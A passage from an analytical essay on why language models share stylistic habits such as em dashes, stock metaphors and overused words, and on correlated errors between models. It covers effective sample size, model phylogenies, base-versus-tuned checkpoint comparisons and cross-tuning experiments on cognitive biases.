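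Freeburg proposes that models learn from markdown-heavy web text to mark boundaries with dashes. On this account, pretraining leaves a latent tendency that tuning then amplifies or suppresses. The main evidence for the latent tendency is that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the tuned version used none.

The Llama base model's rate of 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words is weak support for a link with markdown, because it comes from only four dashes in 8,186 words. At the human average, the same text would have had 26. The model used em dashes much less than most human authors do, and a model that had simply learned ordinary punctuation would also produce a few. A result from one Llama model also can't establish what OpenAI's base models were like before tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 may be better evidence for the link, because a request that was mostly about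 formatting removed nearly all of its em dashes. But the request also asked for "flowing prose", which may have changed the style in other ways.

Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test, because it attributes a high rate of em dashes to amplification and a low rate to suppression. Freeburg proposes testing it with a model trained on text with very little markdown. The model that Levine and colleagues trained on English from before 1931 would be a natural candidate, since markdown dates from 2004. It could also test a rival theory, that models picked up em dashes from nineteenth-century books, which predicts that this model would use many em dashes, while Freeburg's predicts few.

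### Galton's problem

Habits that nearly all models share, such as comparing time to a river, are harder to interpret, because finding a habit in 20 models is not the same as confirming it in 20 separate experiments.

Anthropologists have dealt with the same temptation to count related cases as independent evidence for over a century. Suppose that ten neighbouring societies have the same marriage rule and the same inheritance rule. If one society invented the combination and the other nine copied it, they provide only one case, not ten, as evidence that one rule leads to the other. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889, and it applies equally to species and languages. It is now called *Galton's problem*.

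Language models, like human societies, may not be independent of one another. Two models may descend from the same base model, learn from the same web pages, or acquire traits from another model's output through distillation. Anthropologists first responded to this problem by choosing societies that were far apart, as in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 cultures. The equivalent for language models is to take one from each developer. This removes the most obvious duplicates but not the effects of shared web crawls or of training on other models' output.

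### How many independent models are there?

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give as precise an average as the correlated cases we actually have. If *n* models each have variance *v* on some measure, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

(*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For independent models it would be *v* divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

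effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 20 models and a correlation *r* of 0.8, the effective number of independent models is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. More models would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.25. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about asking one model the same question repeatedly, and the same arithmetic applies to different models.

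The formula also shows why more versions from the same developers add little independent evidence. For example, if five developers each have four models, with hypothetical correlations of 0.8 within a developer and 0.3 between developers, the average correlation is about 0.38 and the 20 models are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. One model from each developer would already be equivalent to about 2.3.

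Measured correlations are often lower than 0.8, but they still reduce the number of independent models that a group is equivalent to. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Researchers have also compared the mistakes of models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

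The second of these judge studies also compared two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. On this task, the average correlation between different models was well over half that between two near-copies of one model.

These figures don't transfer directly to names or metaphors. A correlation between judges' errors applies to one task, and a correlation can't be calculated from a habit that every model shows, because there is no variation. A researcher would have to estimate the correlation from many habits, some of which the models don't share. A high correlation doesn't show that models got their habits from each other, because an intrinsic property would also make their outputs agree. The formula corrects overconfidence about how models trained on different text would behave.

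### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers are useful for comparing models because two good models may agree on a right answer simply because it is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, against an expected 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

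Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the second, but such models may also share pretrained weights, which could explain some of the increase. On the first leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

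This could mean that better models are converging across developers. It could also reflect which questions they still miss. Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be on questions with an especially tempting wrong option, or even a mistake in the answer key. People taking the same test would also tend to choose the tempting options, so random guessing is too low a baseline here, for much the same reason that randomly paired texts were too low a baseline for the hivemind.

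Models from different developers can have an undisclosed relationship. When both were wrong, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The two are almost certainly the same model, so an analysis that treated them as independent would count it twice.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each question, they estimated how often other models' wrong answers coincide, so two models giving the same popular wrong answer no longer counts as evidence of a special link between them. This baseline also removes any error that all models share, so it can only show which pairs are unusually alike.

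They then tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, adjusting for length and character frequency. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Models that wrote less alike also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with a modest average correlation of −0.216.

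The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated the uncertainty for each benchmark by resampling whole models instead of pairs. Any study that compares models in pairs needs a similar method, or its results will look much more certain than they are.

### Recognising a model from its text

Models share many mistakes and metaphors, but a classifier can reliably tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots, all from different developers. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

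Word choice alone is enough to identify the source model in most cases. Accuracy was still 88.9% after punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled. The differences also go beyond wording, because accuracy stayed above 91% when another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese. It fell to 58.1% when that model summarised them. Models in the same family were harder to tell apart. Accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

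These results are compatible with the surveys that found models alike, because a classifier relies only on the features that differ. If every chatbot wrote about a character named Elias in a lighthouse, but one of them usually began with "Certainly!", a classifier would identify that chatbot very accurately even though the stories were no more varied. High accuracy shows that models have some consistent differences, but not how large those differences are compared with what they share.

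The classifier provides more evidence about causes when researchers change the models' training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, from Meta and Google, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model on answers from different models, and the classifier then told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning data can therefore outweigh the differences between base models, at least for the features the classifier uses.

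Sun and colleagues also left one model at a time out of the classifier's training, then had the classifier assign that model's answers to one of the others. With Grok left out, it assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so ChatGPT may just have been the closest match, and the result doesn't establish that Grok learned from ChatGPT. The test also can't show which model copied the other. For example, when ChatGPT was left out, the classifier assigned 55.9% of its answers to Microsoft's Phi-4, a later model trained on a large amount of synthetic text.

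### Family trees

Biologists handle Galton's problem by working out how species are related and building that into their statistics. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted one of their methods to language models. They gave each model 128 short openings taken from mathematical text or computer code, collected 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each continuation for two models, their similarity is

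*S* = Σ*pq* / √(Σ*p*² × Σ*q*²),

with the sums running over all openings and continuations. Suppose there is one opening with two possible continuations, which the first model chooses 80% and 20% of the time and the second 60% and 40%. Then *S* is 0.56 / 0.595, or about 0.94. The distance between the models is −log *S*, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the table of distances into a tree.

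Yax and colleagues checked the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public. With the mathematical openings, the tree matched the true one. With code, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, the method mostly grouped models by family.

One exception is that the tree partly mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, three families from different organisations. Yax and colleagues link this to training on versions of Common Crawl. Models can therefore be close in the tree because they share training text as well as because they share descent. This helps when counting independent cases, since both make models less independent, but it means that the tree alone can't identify the source of a habit.

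A tree also does not fit the history of language models well. Species rarely exchange genes after they separate, but a developer can train a model on text from several unrelated teacher models, giving it something like several parents. Ancestors remain in use alongside their descendants, so the algorithm places Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch even though it belongs at a fork. Because chat services add hidden text to the user's prompt, Yax and colleagues analysed most closed models separately.

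How closely two models are related may also depend on which behaviour is being compared. Tieman and Markou found that, with accuracy held fixed, differences in meaning between two models' answers predicted their shared mistakes weakly or not at all, while the compression measure predicted them better. A tree built from the first few characters of a continuation may correct for the wrong kind of relatedness when the habit is an opinion or a character's name. A researcher counting independent cases of such a habit would do better to measure relatedness on similar habits and to use training histories wherever developers have published them.

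## Comparisons of a base model with its tuned versions

A base model and its tuned versions share one architecture and one pretraining run, because tuning starts from the base model's parameters. If a habit changes from one version to the next, the cause is either the tuning or a difference in how the researcher prompted the versions. Two developers' models differ in pretraining, tuning and often architecture, so comparing them rarely shows which of these produced a habit.

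The method needs *checkpoints*, copies of a model that its developer saved during training. Many developers of open models publish only a base model and a finished one. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the checkpoints in between for its Olmo models and for Tülu 3, its tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. With these, a researcher can see whether a habit first appears after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning.

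### Words that arrive with tuning

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) investigates why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from their midpoints. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The tuned version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version.

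That percentage is less precise than it looks. In a corpus of about 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences, so one more "nuanced" from the base model would have greatly reduced the increase. Most of the words at the top of the list have the same base rate, and "radar" is there only because several of the abstracts were about radar. The verb "underscore" is a more reliable example, rising from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. Still, the list as a whole captures chatbot vocabulary. It includes 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had named as overused, and the tuned model used 813 of the list's 814 words significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

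Tuning raises the rate of these words, but Llama's tuning included instruction examples, preference training, safety training and training to use tools, any of which could be responsible. Juzek and Ward suspected preference training, so they tested whether people prefer text that uses more of the listed words. They had the tuned Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve", and picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in their use of the listed words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the listed words.

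A preference this slight could still matter, because preference training pushes the model in the same direction over a great many comparisons, but it isn't certain that the preference exists. The headline test gives *p* < 0.01 by treating every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is also 52.4%, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 50%. (The very small *p*-value reported for that model compares the estimate with zero rather than 50%.) Raters also chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have noticed the word and been put off by it.

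Even if raters clearly preferred the overused words, that would not show which training stage caused the overuse, because the instruction examples might have been full of the same words. Juzek and Ward reply that nobody has shown that instruction tuning causes word overuse. But comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't rule it out.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a construction that readers complain about in both English and Mandarin. It covered 12 checkpoints, including intermediate ones, from five open model families. The construction became more frequent from the base model to SFT in all five families, and again after DPO in the two families that publish a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data for those two families, the construction appeared in a larger share of preferred answers than of rejected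 ones, with a relative difference of 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

This suggests that both stages contribute, but the rates were very low. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. Tuning made the open models use the construction more, but most still used it less than people do, so something else may explain the excess in the commercial models. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and propose to test it by retraining a model on edited preference pairs.

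### The responsible stage varies

Tuning can also suppress a habit, as it may have done with the few em dashes Freeburg found in a base Llama model. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 7B gave advice that lost sight of what the user wanted to achieve. On one group of test prompts, the rate was 52.3% for the base model, 52.3% after SFT and 13.8% after DPO. On another group, most of the improvement came with SFT.

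The tuning stage most responsible for a change can also depend on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models as they wrote stories. The branching factor is roughly the number of continuations that have a substantial probability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

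Fine-tuning data makes at least as much difference. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared three lines of models trained from the base model Olmo 3 7B. It measured variety as the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 tasks. In the first line, SFT on answers from two reasoning models removed 62% of the base model's variety. The developers started the second line from that fine-tuned model and trained it on answers from a wider set of sources, which brought its variety back up to 38% below the base model's. DPO then removed another 23 points from the second line but only 4 from the first, which had little variety left to lose. The third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's variety.

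There is no general answer to which stage causes a habit, so any finding needs to be stated for a specific habit, model and dataset. The claim that tuning narrows the output is too broad, since one of these fine-tuning steps widened it.

### Did pretraining come first?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn during pretraining to give nearly the same answer every time, and that tuning only reveals or strengthens the tendency. They began with the 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* survey and sampled 50 answers to each from every tuned checkpoint. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

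| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already strong after SFT, before any preference training. The requests that drew the most repetitive answers at one stage also tended to draw them at the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

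The conclusion fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. In both Tülu models, DPO added about 0.09, which is roughly the gap that Davey and colleagues found between the similarity of two people's answers and that of two models' answers. A score of 0.706 is also not high for answers to one request, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of 0.703 to 0.723 for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas. On this measure, the smaller Tülu model may not have converged much until preference training. The table also lacks a column for the base models, because they can't answer such requests without special prompts. Without that column, nobody can tell how much of the similarity SFT added.

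### Teaching only the form of a metaphor

To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors involved the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they expected to see. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. One image was clearly the most common for most topics, although the fine-tuning metaphors had taught the model only the form.

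The next runs added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. In one run, the metaphors used the model's existing favourite image. In another, they used food, describing time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of sushi left out too long. The table gives the share of answers that used the favourite image in a version of the experiment that adjusted all of the model's parameters.

| Topic and favourite image | Form only | Favourite added once | Food metaphor added once |
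|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

A single training example of the model's most frequent image for a topic usually made that image much more common. After a single example of a food metaphor, the food image appeared in none of the answers. The main experiments, which trained only a small set of added parameters, gave a similar result. In those experiments, Fortier and colleagues also tried the model's sixth most frequent image for each topic, which appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. They conclude from this that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

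Their own follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training set, the model learned to compare time to a sandwich. It is unclear whether the number of copies or their share of the training set matters. Seven copies are under 1% of a set this small, but the same share of two million examples would be many thousands. A developer whose instruction data came from one chatbot could easily have hundreds of examples of the metaphor that chatbot uses most.

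The last column of the table shows that the food images failed, but the favourites still became less common in all five topics, with the photograph falling from 79% to 32%. One odd example per topic seems to have reduced homogeneity directly. Fortier and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and suggest that diversifying the instruction data may not have that effect. The averages in the main experiments fell less, from 39% to 32%, and differences between training runs could account for some of the change.

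The model may also have learned some of Claude's taste along with the sentence pattern, because Fortier and colleagues had Claude write the 30 training metaphors and asked it for creative ones.

### Base models that answer like assistants

The most direct evidence comes from base models. Fortier and colleagues prompted three of them in three ways to complete a metaphor. The plainest prompt introduced a metaphor about time and stopped after "time is". Another included three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, as examples. The last added "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt to imitate a chatbot.

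With the plain prompt, the answers varied widely, comparing time to a rubber band or a worm, for example. Adding the chatbot's opening made the answers much more alike. The table lists each base model's most common image with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
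| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a base model can already have a strong preference for one image, and that a few friendly words can bring it out. At least some of the habit therefore comes from pretraining. But pretraining combines a corpus with an objective, and this evidence doesn't separate their effects. Fortier and colleagues go beyond it when they suggest that convergence "may arise naturally from the objectives underlying LM training".

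The models' favourite images suggest that the training objective is not a complete explanation. All three models learned to predict the next token, yet one used the river most often and the other two used the thief. Something other than the objective must have caused this difference, and the mix of training text is an obvious candidate. The images all three share, such as shadows and bridges, are not evidence for the objective either, because the models learned from overlapping web text. If that text often compares doubt to a shadow, three good predictors will all make the same comparison.

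All three models did show the more general habit of settling on *some* image. Each had its own pretraining corpus, but web pages make up a large part of all three corpora, and stock phrases are common on the web. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the corpora in detail. They report a preliminary finding that the frequency of an image in pretraining text does not by itself predict convergence. This argues against the simplest version of the corpus explanation, but other features of the corpus, such as the kind of page on which an image appears, could still matter. Separating the effect of the corpus from that of the training objective would require training on different text with the same objective.

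The study also has no human comparison. People asked to complete "time is" might well say "a thief" or "a river" too, though probably less than 85% of the time.

The prompt can also make the answers more varied and change their subject matter. In a further test on metaphors for time, a prompt with three familiar metaphors as examples led to the river in 82% of answers and the thief in 17%. With three sensible but less familiar examples, those shares fell to 27% and 2%, and the remaining answers used 26 different images. Examples about nature led to more images from nature. A base model seems to have many possible distributions of answers, some narrow and some wide, and the prompt determines which one the researcher sees.

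### Why tuning can still reduce variety

Other studies have found that tuned models vary less than base models. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. When asked to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also overuse. The base models spread their choices much more evenly, but they also picked 7 most often. Tuning seems to have exaggerated a preference left by pretraining.

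The models also played rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program that could read each model's probabilities and choose the best reply. A predictable player loses badly to such an opponent. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
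| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT made the model more predictable and DPO made it even more so, which matches the large increase in similarity that Fortier and colleagues found in Tülu after DPO. In a small poetry contest, human judges chose a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, but never as the most pleasant. Pleasantness was more closely associated with overall preference than originality was, so training on people's preferences might well favour pleasant and predictable poems.

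Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a model can stand in for a population of different people. Each model played 150 people who named, twice over, the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Real people differ from one another more than each differs from their own earlier answer. If a model's "people" are just repeated draws from one distribution, there is no such gap. For each word, the score is

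*d* = average over people of |*within* − *between*| / √2,

where *within* is the difference between one person's two colours and *between* is the average difference between people. Humans scored 15.82 and every model scored lower. Preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 on average, a small amount on this scale. In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, it also reduced the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing.

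This study provides little evidence that base models are more varied, though people often cite it for that claim. Four of the five pairs compared an instruction-tuned model with a preference-trained one. The fifth included a true base model, Llama 2, which Murthy and colleagues dropped because it gave too many invalid answers. Some pairs also differed in their instruction data because different organisations had tuned the models.

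These results and those of Fortier and colleagues fit together if a base model is a mixture of many kinds of writer. Suppose that it continues a plain prompt as a helpful explainer 10% of the time, and that explainers compare time to a river in 80% of cases. The rest of the time it writes as someone else, and those other writers choose the river in 10% of cases. The river then appears in

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

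of answers. Now suppose that tuning makes the model write as the explainer 95% of the time and changes nothing else. The river's share rises to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10%, or 76.5%. Tuning has greatly reduced the variety of the output, and yet the explainer's fondness for rivers came entirely from pretraining. A prompt that starts with "Sure! Happy to help." would have much the same effect on the base model.

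*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of tuned models that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. In its experiments, pushing two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along that direction tended to make them write as helpful kinds of people. The tuned assistant therefore seems to build on characters that the base model could already play.

Tuning must do more than select one writer from the mixture, because otherwise the tuned model would have the same favourites as the base model in its assistant mode. After Fortier and colleagues taught Llama only the form of a metaphor, it still preferred the river and the shadow, but its favourites for the other three topics had changed. Given the chatbot's opening, the base version of Olmo 3 7B compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, whereas the published sample answers from its SFT, DPO and finished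 versions all compare time to a river. That is only one answer per version, and the tuned models received a differently worded request, but three rivers in a row would be very unlikely if the river's share were still at most 15%. Tuning probably moved Olmo from one stock image to another, the one that most other chatbots use.

Some of the variety that tuning removes may not be worth keeping, such as wrong answers. The study of Olmo 3's three lines separated the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones. Narrowing among right answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83% on prompts that test whether a model follows formatting instructions. In story writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, tuning cut variety by 63%, but a model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

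### Matching the prompts

A base model and a tuned model rarely get the same prompt, which is the main technical difficulty in comparing them. A tuned model is built to take prompts in a *chat template*, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A base model may never have been trained on these markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when prompts contained them. The paper therefore used plain prompts for the base version, and the word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of its answers to introspective questions, compared with 34% for the tuned version. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of tuning with that of the template.

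The same problem affects *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares four stages of OLMo 2 7B. It uses plain prompts for the base model and the chat template for the others, so a difference between the base and SFT versions could come from the tuning or the prompt format. Differences between the later stages don't have this problem because those stages all use the template. West and Potts also worded some instructions differently for the base model, and they gave Llama 3.1 Instruct an extra message saying it was an expert at following instructions. Juzek and Ward avoided the problem by giving both versions the same plain prompt, which works for continuing an abstract but not for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

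Fortier and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the template may reduce variety by itself. A researcher can check for this by running the tuned model with and without the template. If a habit disappears without the template, the model has probably learned to show it only when acting as an assistant. For the base model, they can try several prompts that make the task clear and report the whole range of results, not only the most or least varied.

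Invalid answers can also distort the comparison. When Fortier and colleagues used the plain prompt, their program often failed to find the image in the base model's answer because the sentence didn't follow the expected pattern. They take this messiness as a sign of variety, and it partly is, but the program can also miss a habit in sentences it can't read. Discarding those answers doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones may be unusually conventional.

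Sampling settings also affect the comparison. The Olmo 3 study used a temperature of 0.6 for every version, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same setting allows a fair comparison of the models themselves, but may not reflect how people use them. West and Potts tested whether raising the temperature would make the tuned models as random as the base model. The tuned models' choice of tokens became as uncertain as the base model's, but the numbers they produced were still less evenly distributed.

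### Base models that have already met chatbots

Recent base models have learned from chatbot text, and prompting can't undo this. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that more and more developers add instruction data before the official tuning begins, and Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data contained chatbot text from several sources. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as its main base model because recent Llama and Mistral base models may have been trained on other models' output.

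If a habit appears only after tuning, and the prompts are well matched, the tuning is the likely cause. A habit already present in the base model may still have originated in preference training, because another developer's model could have acquired it during that training, and the base model could then have learned it from that model's text on the web.

The prompt "Sure! Happy to help." is especially prone to this problem because it resembles what a chatbot writes. A base model trained on chatbot transcripts may continue it with what usually comes next in them. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models to converge, and suggest that its pretraining data may have included more instruction-like text. If so, part of what they found in base models could be an effect of earlier tuning.

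Running the same prompts on the model that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931 would help settle this, provided the test used the base version, not the one they trained with Claude's help for conversation. If most answers after a helpful opening still used the same image, chatbot text could not be the reason. Comparing the base model with its counterpart trained on modern web text would show whether web text changes which image is most common or how often it appears.

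## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

To learn how a model would have behaved with other fine-tuning data, researchers have to fine-tune it themselves, because comparing a developer's checkpoints only shows when a habit appeared. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so they can train one base model several times on different examples, as Fortier and colleagues did with their river and sandwich metaphors. They can also swap whole datasets between base models.

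### Two base models and two instruction sets

The experiment by Itzhak and colleagues comes closest to testing every combination of base model and tuning data. In a method they call *cross-tuning*, they tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Flan and Tulu-2. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks with a single question and answer per example, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. The original developers had tuned T5 on Flan and OLMo on Tulu-2.

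They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have found in people. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, the neutral version asks what share of some resources to allocate. The other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If mentioning 74% raises the answer, the model shows the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect and a negative score means the opposite of the human bias.

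The table gives the scores of all 12 models on two of the biases. The framing effect is a change in choice when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains.

| Base model and instruction set | Framing effect, by seed | Mean | Loss aversion, by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | 0.19 |
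| OLMo, Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | −0.09 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.17 |
| T5, Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends mainly on the base model. Every OLMo run scored higher than every T5 run, and the main effect of the base model is 0.375, compared with 0.035 for the instruction set. Loss aversion depends mainly on the instruction set. Every Tulu-2 run scored higher than every Flan run, and the main effect of the instruction set is 0.235, compared with 0.025 for the base model. With 32 biases to choose from, one split this clean could occur by chance. Still, the two cases suggest that biases may not all have the same origin.

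Some bias scores varied widely between random seeds. For status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. For in-group bias, the runs of T5 on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. A researcher who had trained only one of these T5 models would have reported either a strong bias or none, depending on the seed. The overall score on a general-knowledge test never differed by more than 0.02 between seeds, so a stable benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model's bias scores are also stable.

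### Measuring which models are alike

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores as a *bias vector* and measured the distances between these vectors. They then grouped the models by base model or by instruction set and asked which grouping fits better. Their main measure was the *silhouette score*. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other models in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Its score is

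*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*),

and the silhouette score of the grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, close to 0 when they overlap, and negative when models are closer to the wrong group.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per test scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per test scenario |
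|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction set | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model fits best in every column, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But a score of 0.104 is low. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases, so sharing a base made two models only about 11% closer, compared with about 4% for sharing an instruction set. Variation between seeds lowers both percentages, so the base model's influence may be larger than 11% suggests. The base model's advantage shrinks from nearly fourfold to about twofold when each vector contains separate scores for the individual test scenarios.

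The last column shows a replication with six models that other researchers had already tuned. These researchers started from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B and used either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The result agrees with the main one, but it is weak evidence by itself. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping could not have passed the 5% significance test used for the main result.

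"Pretraining" also covers several possible causes here. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text and has separate parts for reading input and writing output. They also differ in size and training corpus. Any of these differences could explain why OLMo is more sensitive to framing. In the replication, Llama 2 and Mistral have the same objective and similar architectures, which makes the corpus a more likely explanation, but this is only one pair of base models, and their developers have not published the training text.

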